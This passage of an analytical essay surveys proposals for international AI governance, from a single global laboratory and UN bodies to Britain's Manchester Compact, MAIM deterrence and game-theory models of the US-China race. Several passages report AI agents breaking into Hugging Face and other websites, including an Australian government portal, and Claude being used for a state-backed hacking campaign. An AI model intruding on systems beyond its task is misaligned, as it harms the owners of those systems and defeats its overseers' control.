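A single laboratory would be a prime target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that governments can keep large secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 workers. But Klaus Fuchs, a scientist on the project, passed information from it to the Soviet Union. An international laboratory would also have to hire people from countries that spy on each other. Even if the weights were split up so that no one person could steal a model, an employee could still remember how to train it and tell others.

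Several companies already hold valuable model weights, though, and a thief can target the one with the weakest defences. One heavily guarded site might well lose fewer secrets than five ordinary companies, but a successful theft from it would be worse.

A single team could also make a mistake that nobody outside could notice. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure. MacAskill worries that a single laboratory could make slow, incompetent decisions and, like a global regulator, put too much power in one place.

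The best reply is that a laboratory without rivals can pause its work. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable, and a company with a competitor close behind can rarely do so. The laboratory would keep this advantage only while the ban on everyone else held. If its leaders suspected that a secret project was three months behind them, they would feel the same pressure to hurry that companies feel now.

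Customers would also lose some of the benefits of competition, which tends to lower prices and lead companies to try more ideas. The consortium would leave specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or detecting fraud, to private companies. MacAskill would keep some competition by having companies bid for the project's contracts, as Intelsat did. Neither arrangement would give people much choice of frontier model.

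### What would persuade the leaders to join

The United States would give up the most, because it is ahead. MacAskill argues that it would gain partners to share the cost, foreign researchers who might otherwise stay away, and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also apply pressure, as the Netherlands could by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He concedes that such threats seem unlikely now, but thinks allies might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and they would have no say in it.

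Countries that stayed outside the project but did not train frontier models would get cheap access to some of its AI, trade in AI products and a promise that the project would not use AI against their sovereignty. They would also receive part of the 10% of shares set aside for well-behaved countries. Half of those shares would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.9% of the project if every country qualified. That is little compensation for giving up its frontier AI industry, although 0.9% of a project that could do nearly all human work might be worth an enormous amount.

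Beijing would also have to believe that the project would keep providing the promised rewards. A government that controlled a superintelligence might no longer need anything from the countries it had promised to reward. Forethought says it is an open question whether anyone could enforce the agreement once one member had a decisive advantage. The off-switches and divided weights are meant to help, but in MacAskill's plan only the founders have them, and the founders do not include China.

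Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would like the world's best scientists to complete the last steps to AGI together in something like CERN. Kratsios has made clear that the White House is much less open to international control. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits both companies and countries. MacAskill supplies many of the details, but his proposed American majority, which might win over Washington, would give Beijing a strong reason to stay out.

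## Common principles through the United Nations, the G20 and China's proposed organisation

A ban, a limit on the speed of AI development or a single laboratory would require the United States and China to give up something valuable. Diplomats have mostly started instead with agreements that require so little that nearly every country can join. These typically commit countries to sharing research, reporting accidents and testing models in the same way.

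Supporters of this route think binding limits need groundwork. If companies in the United States and China reported serious incidents on the same form, and government testers in both countries ran the same tests, officials would have common evidence about the dangers and some practice in sharing information they would rather keep private. Negotiators of a later treaty could borrow definitions that both sides already used. Very little of this exists. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but no international rule would require a Chinese company to tell Americans about a similar failure. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that even New York and California have had to coordinate on what counts as an AI incident.

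Governments began protecting the ozone layer with the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which they promised little more than to cooperate on research and exchange information. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to binding limits on the chemicals responsible. But by then scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and industry could develop substitutes at a tolerable price. The UN climate convention of 1992 also began with modest duties, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Slowing frontier AI looks more like the climate case, because the limits would be expensive and there is no obvious substitute.

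The other argument is that a body with 193 members is fairer. Most countries train no frontier models, but their people would suffer if one went badly wrong. Membership gives these countries a say, though they may not use it to ask for limits. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, data and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. A very wide agreement is therefore likely to be about spreading AI at least as much as restraining it.

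### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025, but China has not signed. The treaty needed only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members.

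Members must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to seek redress when an AI system has violated their rights. For private companies, each government may apply the treaty's duties directly or choose other measures.

Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover defence. It also mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. A company could therefore probably train a very dangerous model without putting its government in breach of the convention, at least until someone used the model. The convention may do some good in courts, welfare offices and police stations, but its drafters did not design it to prevent a race to superintelligence.

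### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish safety plans and to identify risks they would consider intolerable.

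Later summits put less emphasis on danger, and more countries signed their statements as the texts became vaguer about the risks. The name changed from AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to AI Action Summit in Paris and AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. China signed the Paris statement in February 2025, which dealt largely with inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

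### The UN panel, the Dialogue and the Security Council

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The first is a scientific panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to CADE (2026), a civil society project, the panel's 40 experts come from every UN region and serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and campaigners.

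The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its members found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They also pointed out that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that doing so would politicise the science. That may help the panel keep the confidence of both Washington and Beijing, but it leaves governments to decide how to respond to the findings.

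The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set out four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of where views seemed to be converging. They recorded calls to protect children, invest in poorer countries and share knowledge, but no government took on a new duty.

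Some experts who discussed the results at a Brookings forum later that month were optimistic, and several said this was the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and noted a mismatch between the two mandates, since the panel has three years to work but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, took part at working level and talked mainly about adoption and growth.

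The UN Security Council has much greater power because it can issue orders that bind every UN member. Its briefing on AI on 23 September 2026 created no obligations, however, and the United States and China could each veto any order that followed. Participants at the Brookings forum had already doubted that the autumn session of the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific. One suggestion was a joint response to incidents involving models with freely downloadable weights.

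### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it at a ceremony attended by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

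Twelve of the original signatories are Asian and 10 are African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The rest include Russia and Serbia in Europe, and Brazil and Cuba in Latin America. By November the organisation had 38 founding members. China was then the first to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

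President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. Fortune (2026) reports that he warned of "historical injustice in AI" and promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years. He also offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning tool. These offers are useful but small. A thousand training places a year, spread across the developing world, would give most countries a few dozen at best. Tanner and colleagues' participants suggested that China has done more for other countries' capacity by releasing models that anyone can download, though these releases also worry people who fear misuse.

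Western observers suspect that the organisation is mainly a way for Beijing to lead a bloc. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) presents Xi's speech as part of an effort to challenge American dominance. Speakers at the Brookings forum said the organisation offered more optics than clear commitments, and complained that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They were right about Western countries, but African countries made up about a third of the original signatories.

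The criticism that the proposed organisation's commitments are weak is harder to answer. Its published aims do not mention inspections, penalties or limits on training, so it would not by itself slow a Chinese company. Its members could add such duties later, but without the United States they would be regulating only China's side of the AI race.

The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. By the summer it had 24 signatories. Participants at the forum feared that the two groups together would deepen the world's division into American and Chinese camps, although Kazakhstan has joined both.

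### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to use the position to broker an agreement. In September he described Britain as a potential "honest broker" because of its ties with Washington, Beijing and the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

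- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. Its leaders believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their statement that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports one of their examples: OpenAI valued its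 research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

According to Faisal, the institute's leaders also told Burnham in the letter that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Taken literally, this means that no current frontier model meets the first guardrail, and a strict version would amount to the ban that MIRI wants. Burnham has not proposed such a ban. Negotiators will presumably weaken the guardrail to something like a duty to test for loss of control and to keep a way of shutting a model down.

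The second and third guardrails are more practical, and both resemble what Amodei wants from American law. The institute could do some of the checking, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that 10 other countries have similar bodies, but that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was expected to give the institute access to its new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month.

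A British law could require access, at least for models sold in Britain. Burnham would rather reach an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes some sense, because a company might launch its products elsewhere if British law were strict. It also means Britain will be asking other governments to accept independent checks that it has not yet made compulsory at home.

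### The G20's statement on national sovereignty

Britain's larger problem is that the G20 has agreed to something quite different. On 2 September 2026, under the American presidency, its ministers issued an innovation statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. In it, they asked each country to make its own rules for new technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over them. They added that consumers will decide which AI models best meet their needs. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that all 20 countries had agreed (IANS, 2026).

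The ministers also endorsed the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these principles, governments should apply existing rules where they can, write new ones only to fill gaps, and consider what is lost by delaying a technology. International cooperation is to be voluntary. Neither text mentions the danger of people losing control of AI.

The statement does not rule out the Manchester Compact, which binds nobody, and its sentence on sovereignty allows "engagement in international discussions". The United States could sign the four guardrails if each government remained free to decide how to apply them. An international inspector with a right to enter American companies would be harder to reconcile with the statement. Since the G20 works by consensus, President Trump could block any stronger wording, and he has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence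 a "HOAX". Stanciuc notes that he has acknowledged some lesser risks, which gives Burnham a starting point for persuading him.

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, similarly argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of both the United States and China. China may be easier to persuade to sign than the United States, because it has endorsed most international declarations on AI since Bletchley. It is much less clear whether China would let foreign experts check its developers.

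Time is also short. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, but Burnham will not host the leaders' summit until November 2027, and he has admitted that the world cannot wait that long. If the doubling rate in the UN panel's report held for another year, AI agents' capacity for software tasks would be three to eight times greater by the summit.

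### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have been trying for much longer to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Members of the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons began discussing them in 2014 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that international humanitarian law applies and that humans remain responsible. In 2023 Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026.

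The procedure made that deadline hard to meet. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any military power among them can block an agreement. Their expert group had a mandate only to formulate the elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in November 2026. Even after a successful report, most of the work of negotiating and ratifying a treaty would have remained. Lack of support was a smaller obstacle, since 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in December 2024 and only three, including Russia, voted against. In July 2026, twelve years after the talks began, Guterres was still calling for controls.

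This is a discouraging precedent for binding limits on frontier AI, because autonomous weapons are easier to picture than superintelligence and campaigners have had years to build support. It is less discouraging for modest proposals such as a duty to report accidents, which would require governments to give up much less than weapons their armies wanted. But the 2019 principles were also supposed to be a first step, and seven years later they had not led to a treaty.

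### Whether the texts change anything

Critics often complain that governments sign these documents because they require nothing, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. The G7, for example, has a voluntary framework, the Hiroshima AI Process, in which companies report how they manage risks. Officials updated it in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to it in the texts that G7 leaders adopted a month later.

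Turobov (2025) is more hopeful. He finds that nine years of G20 documents show a consistently cooperative approach to AI, which successive presidencies have kept separate from great-power rivalry. That describes the documents fairly, but the cooperative language did not stop the United States from cutting China off from its best chips during the same years, or China from setting out to replace them. Nor did it ensure that the United States took part when G20 leaders adopted their declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes.

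The best results have come from institutions that developed around the summits. The AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and non-profits around the world use its testing tools. These gains in safety depended on skilled staff and on companies' willingness to cooperate, and that willingness now looks uncertain. The international network that such institutes formed in 2024 left out China, so it has done little to build trust between China and the United States, the two countries that matter most.

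In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. If they are right, governments have a reason to draft reporting rules and common tests now, even if nobody adopts them, so that officials have them ready after a serious accident. The plan would fail if the first accident serious enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing were also too serious to recover from.

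## The case against global rules

The United States has signed some vague declarations on AI, but it rejects anything like a global regulator. Some opponents of global rules want each country to write its own. Others think democracies are safer keeping a long lead over China than relying on its promises. Still others think rival governments can restrain each other better with threats than with treaties. American officials often mix these arguments, but different evidence would count against each of them.

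### Sovereignty and innovation

Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, made the fullest official case for national control when he rejected global governance of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to the UN transcript, he said that broad regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He preferred to rely on free citizens, independent nations and "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen".

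When countries have different rules, a government that bans something useful can see its neighbours benefiting and change its mind. If one body set the rules for everyone, nobody could make that comparison. Voters can also remove a government that regulates badly, but they have little control over an international agency, which is partly why some people fear a world authority.

The United States opposes UN efforts to control AI, but it does not object to treaties in general. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), it called those efforts "counterproductive", but also called compliance with arms control agreements essential and urged other countries to hold violators accountable. The main difference between the two cases seems to be how dangerous American officials think AI is. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from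 CSIS, a Washington research institute, also connects the American position to doubts about large-scale risks. Kratsios had listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" he thought endangered progress.

President Trump put the position more bluntly in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle "something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", but that the Justice Department would watch it closely.

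On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that people must manage very carefully. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also has "globalist", but *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), which relied on White House pool reports, has "robust". The wording matters because a president who opposed only globalist regulation could still accept a strict American law.

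Either version leaves some room for a deal between two governments. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" (here meaning AI in general) at the Shenzhen meeting, though the ministry described no safety mechanism. A pact like Wagman's, in which Washington and Beijing agree on warning signs, would need no authority above either government. An international body with its own inspectors would be much harder to reconcile with what Trump said.

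The argument for national control is weakest when one country's decisions endanger another. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents hacked several websites, including an Australian government portal. Australian voters had no say in how an American company ran its AI, and an Australian law could not easily have prevented the intrusion.

American policy may also leave other countries less independent than Kratsios implied. He offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology, but CSIS says the export programme aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. A government that ran its hospitals on American chips and models would depend heavily on what Washington allowed. Russia's representative at the Security Council made a similar complaint about Western countries, asking who would decide which uses of AI were responsible.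 But Russia wanted the UN to coordinate AI policy, as long as it respected national laws.

Neither Kratsios nor Trump said in these speeches what evidence would change his mind. Their position would be hardest to defend after a serious accident that began in one country and did most of its damage in others, if the first country's regulators had little reason to prevent it. If national regulators caught such failures early and warned each other, there would be less need for an international body.

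### Staying ahead of China

Some people take the dangers of AI very seriously but think it would be worse for China to lead. Anthropic's head of national security made this case to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He argued that the leading country will decide whether AI systems reflect democratic or authoritarian values, and said the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance", not coexistence. Chhabra was arguing for export controls and did not discuss a treaty, but if he is right about Beijing's aims, Chinese leaders might well treat an agreement as a chance to catch up.

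He also gave an example of how China might use the technology. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers backed by the Chinese state using Claude to target about 30 organisations. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Chhabra says China is strong in most of what AI needs except chips. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times as much as the United States, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers were probably making about a hundred times as many of them.

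Chhabra therefore wanted to keep powerful chips out of China and tighten controls on the machines that make them. He thought the machines offered more lasting leverage, because smugglers can move finished chips but a whole production line is very hard to replace. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips or using American models remotely, which the US chip rule of November 2026 partly addresses. Finally, he recommended voluntary safety standards shared with allies, so he did not oppose all international cooperation.

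*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, goes further and calls for a complete ban on selling China advanced AI chips or advanced chip-making machines. It reports that only two of 22 notable Chinese models were allegedly trained on Chinese chips. Supporters of such sales argue that they would keep China dependent on American technology. American Compass replies that Western companies made the same argument about earlier industries, then saw China take their technology and push them out.

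Washington has not followed this advice consistently. In December 2025, the month of Chhabra's testimony, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

#### China's record on promises

The case for relying on a lead is stronger if Beijing breaks its word. *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reviewed what China had done since Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. China seemed to be on track to buy the soybeans it had promised, and it had suspended some of its own trade rules. It had done less about the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In March 2026 it announced seven arrests but no convictions, though it gave the FBI useful intelligence. Harding and Smith think Beijing uses enforcement against fentanyl as a bargaining chip.

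They observe that China has generally kept some of the promises that are easy to check. This supports verification more than it counts against agreements. American officials can count soybeans as they arrive, but they cannot see how hard Chinese police are trying to find a supplier of fentanyl ingredients. A promise to stop a training run would also be hard to check unless inspectors could see inside the data centre. China could also make its own list of abandoned agreements, starting with the American withdrawals from the Iran deal and the missile defence treaty.

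Harding and Smith also warn that Chinese diplomats keep another high-level meeting on the calendar so that American officials hesitate to do anything that might spoil it. Talks on AI safety could similarly become a reason to delay new chip controls. Harding and Smith would negotiate over tariffs, visas and farm purchases, but not over the theft of America's best technology.

#### Talks from a position of strength

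Harding and Smith accept limited cooperation where it serves American interests, and some supporters of export controls want much more. Dario Amodei, Chhabra's boss, wants to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping the controls. A country that expects to fall further behind has more reason to negotiate, and a lead gives American companies time to work on safety. But Chinese officials may see safety talks on these terms as another way to keep China second, which Salib expects them to refuse.

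Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. It has also given up some sales by refusing to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms.

A large lead in chips has so far given the United States a surprisingly small lead in AI, since China's best released models are only months behind. If Chinese developers kept pace even as chip controls tightened, the controls would be damaging goodwill and achieving little, and supporters should reconsider them. If the gap grew to two years, the case for the controls would be much stronger, though the United States could then also slow down without losing its lead.

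A lead can also make an agreement safer. If American companies were six months ahead and inspectors could detect a violation within two months, the companies could resume development before China overtook them. People who distrust Beijing should therefore be more willing to accept an agreement if inspections became fast and reliable. They should also be more willing if they came to doubt that American companies could control their own systems, because a lead over China would not solve that problem.

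### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because neither side could check whether the other was complying. They expect the fear of sabotage to hold governments back instead.

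They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a play on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower will attack first because the other could still destroy it in return.

Suppose American companies were about to hand all their AI research over to AI, and Beijing expected superintelligence to follow. Beijing would want to stop the project whether or not the Americans stayed in control of the superintelligence. If they did, they might be able to disarm China, perhaps even neutralising its nuclear weapons. If they lost control, China could be destroyed along with everyone else. Washington would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

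China would first have to find out about the project, through spies, hacked messages or satellite images of data centres. It could then try covert sabotage. An employee working for Beijing might corrupt the training data, or hackers might damage the model so subtly that the researchers blamed an ordinary bug. If that failed, China could openly attack the data centre's power supply or computers, then fire missiles at the building, and finally escalate to a wider conflict. If both governments understood this beforehand, neither should start such a project.

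Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in something like this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to be clear about how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They are also open to inspections and some kinds of agreement, but they think an agreement needs a credible threat behind it.

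Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on a judgement about what its rival may soon be able to build. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate only after an unmistakable attack.

#### Where to draw the line

David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer red lines. A government has to know what would provoke an attack in order to avoid provoking one, and the line has to come early enough for its rival to act. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", their name for recursive self-improvement.

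AI is taking over research gradually, so it's hard to say when a rival should issue a warning, though that shift is a sensible place to look for a line. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reduce such confusion by talking in advance, but those talks would deal with many of the same issues as treaty negotiations.

#### Hidden and dispersed projects

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments could miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to be fairly good at identifying dangerous projects, because frontier projects need huge data centres and AI companies are not very secure.

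Satellites can find the largest data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to improve the next model. A developer could also divide some of the work between many sites. Even a company may not know what its own systems are doing, as OpenAI showed when it was slow to trace the Hugging Face intrusion.

Better security could make this worse, because precautions against the theft of a model's weights would also make it harder for foreign spies to see that a project was harmless, or for a rival to sabotage a dangerous one.

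#### Striking too early

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, discuss the danger of escalation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A government that expected its rival's data centres to be better defended next year would have a reason to attack them now. An ordinary bug might also look like sabotage and lead one nuclear-armed country to retaliate against another.

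MAIM's supporters answer that a government can start with small, covert attacks rather than missiles. They also argue that rivals have a reason to sabotage each other with or without the theory, so it is better to plan for this openly. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

There is some evidence that covert sabotage need not start a war. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Iran did not go to war, but it replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. An AI company with a backup of its model might recover much faster. Iran was also far weaker than the countries it suspected, so its restraint is weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond.

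MIRI's draft treaty also allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, but it would define a violation beforehand and send in inspectors before anyone attacked.

MAIM depends on how early each country's spies learn about the other's AI projects, so the best evidence on whether it would work is secret. It fails if they usually learn too late or cannot tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. If they can reliably identify dangerous training runs in time, MAIM becomes more plausible, but so does a treaty, because each government would already have much of what it needs to catch the other cheating.

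### Doubts about the danger

Strict limits make sense only if AI could cause a catastrophe that ordinary laws and defences would not prevent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against thinking of AI this way. They expected AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also argued that even a very capable system would need access and permission to do much in the world, and that people could withhold both.

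Some critics of global rules preferred to make society more resilient, for example by defending computer networks better, so that no single failure would do too much harm. They thought that confining advanced AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those developers not to fail.

A sceptic of global rules can accept that AI carries some risk. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% might gladly pay for better testing, but would probably not let foreign inspectors into every large data centre or ban some kinds of research for decades. The losses from a ban would be certain, while the 0.1% is a guess.

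Events in 2026 have weakened the sceptics' case, but mostly on how fast AI is advancing. The UN's scientific panel and Britain's AI Security Institute both described rapid progress. The evidence on harm is less clear. The Hugging Face intrusion supports concerns about losing control of AI, but the company's own staff stopped it, which is what resilience is meant to do.

A government can acknowledge some of the danger and still reject global rules. Kratsios dismissed existential risk in 2025. Fourteen months later, Trump spoke of "bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed international regulation just as firmly.

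People who expect slow change should reconsider if AI begins to transform whole industries within months, or if attackers use it to overwhelm well-defended networks. But such evidence might come too late to act on. Sceptics can also fairly complain that even years of good behaviour from current models would do little to reassure MIRI.

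## Do rival states have a reason to hold back?

Many opponents of global rules think that neither the United States nor China can risk slowing down AI development alone, even though each might prefer that both did. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what someone else chooses, helps to show when this is true.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same numbers.

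| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even complete trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

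Now suppose leaders come to believe that a country racing alone could easily lose control of what it builds, which cuts the payoff for doing so from 4 to 2. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back:

- Holding back is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p.
- Racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1.

Holding back is better when 3p is more than p + 1, which means when p, the chance that the other country holds back, is more than 50%. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. If both countries hold back, neither gains by switching alone, but the same is true if both race.

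Trust matters in this version only because belief in the danger has already lowered the payoff from racing alone. The stronger that belief, the less trust a country needs. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a country would need to think its rival 67% likely to hold back, but if it were worth only 1, just over 33% would be enough. Each government also has to guess what the other believes. If Washington thinks Beijing still values racing alone at 4, it should expect Beijing to race, and should then race too, however much it fears the danger.

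### How much danger is enough

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when one game becomes the other. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either neglects safety to go faster, both lose c because of the added danger. A careful country facing a reckless one still has a chance, x, of developing AGI first.

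Two equally careful countries each have a 50% chance of winning. If one goes faster alone, the careful country's chance falls to x and the faster country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of winning and B is the value of coming second. If that gain is larger than c, the harm from the danger of going faster, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint can last. For example, if winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and the careful country has a 25% chance, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so restraint is stable if the harm is greater than 2. Governments could also make restraint stable by sharing the benefits of AI, which would narrow the difference between A and B.

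Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Each can then threaten to race permanently if the other ever races. This threat works best when AGI is probably far off and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. It works less well as AGI approaches, which is when governments are most likely to start taking the danger seriously. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time and finds that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

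Hunter Ash, who opposes slowing down, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that racing makes sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replies that 50% is the right threshold only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

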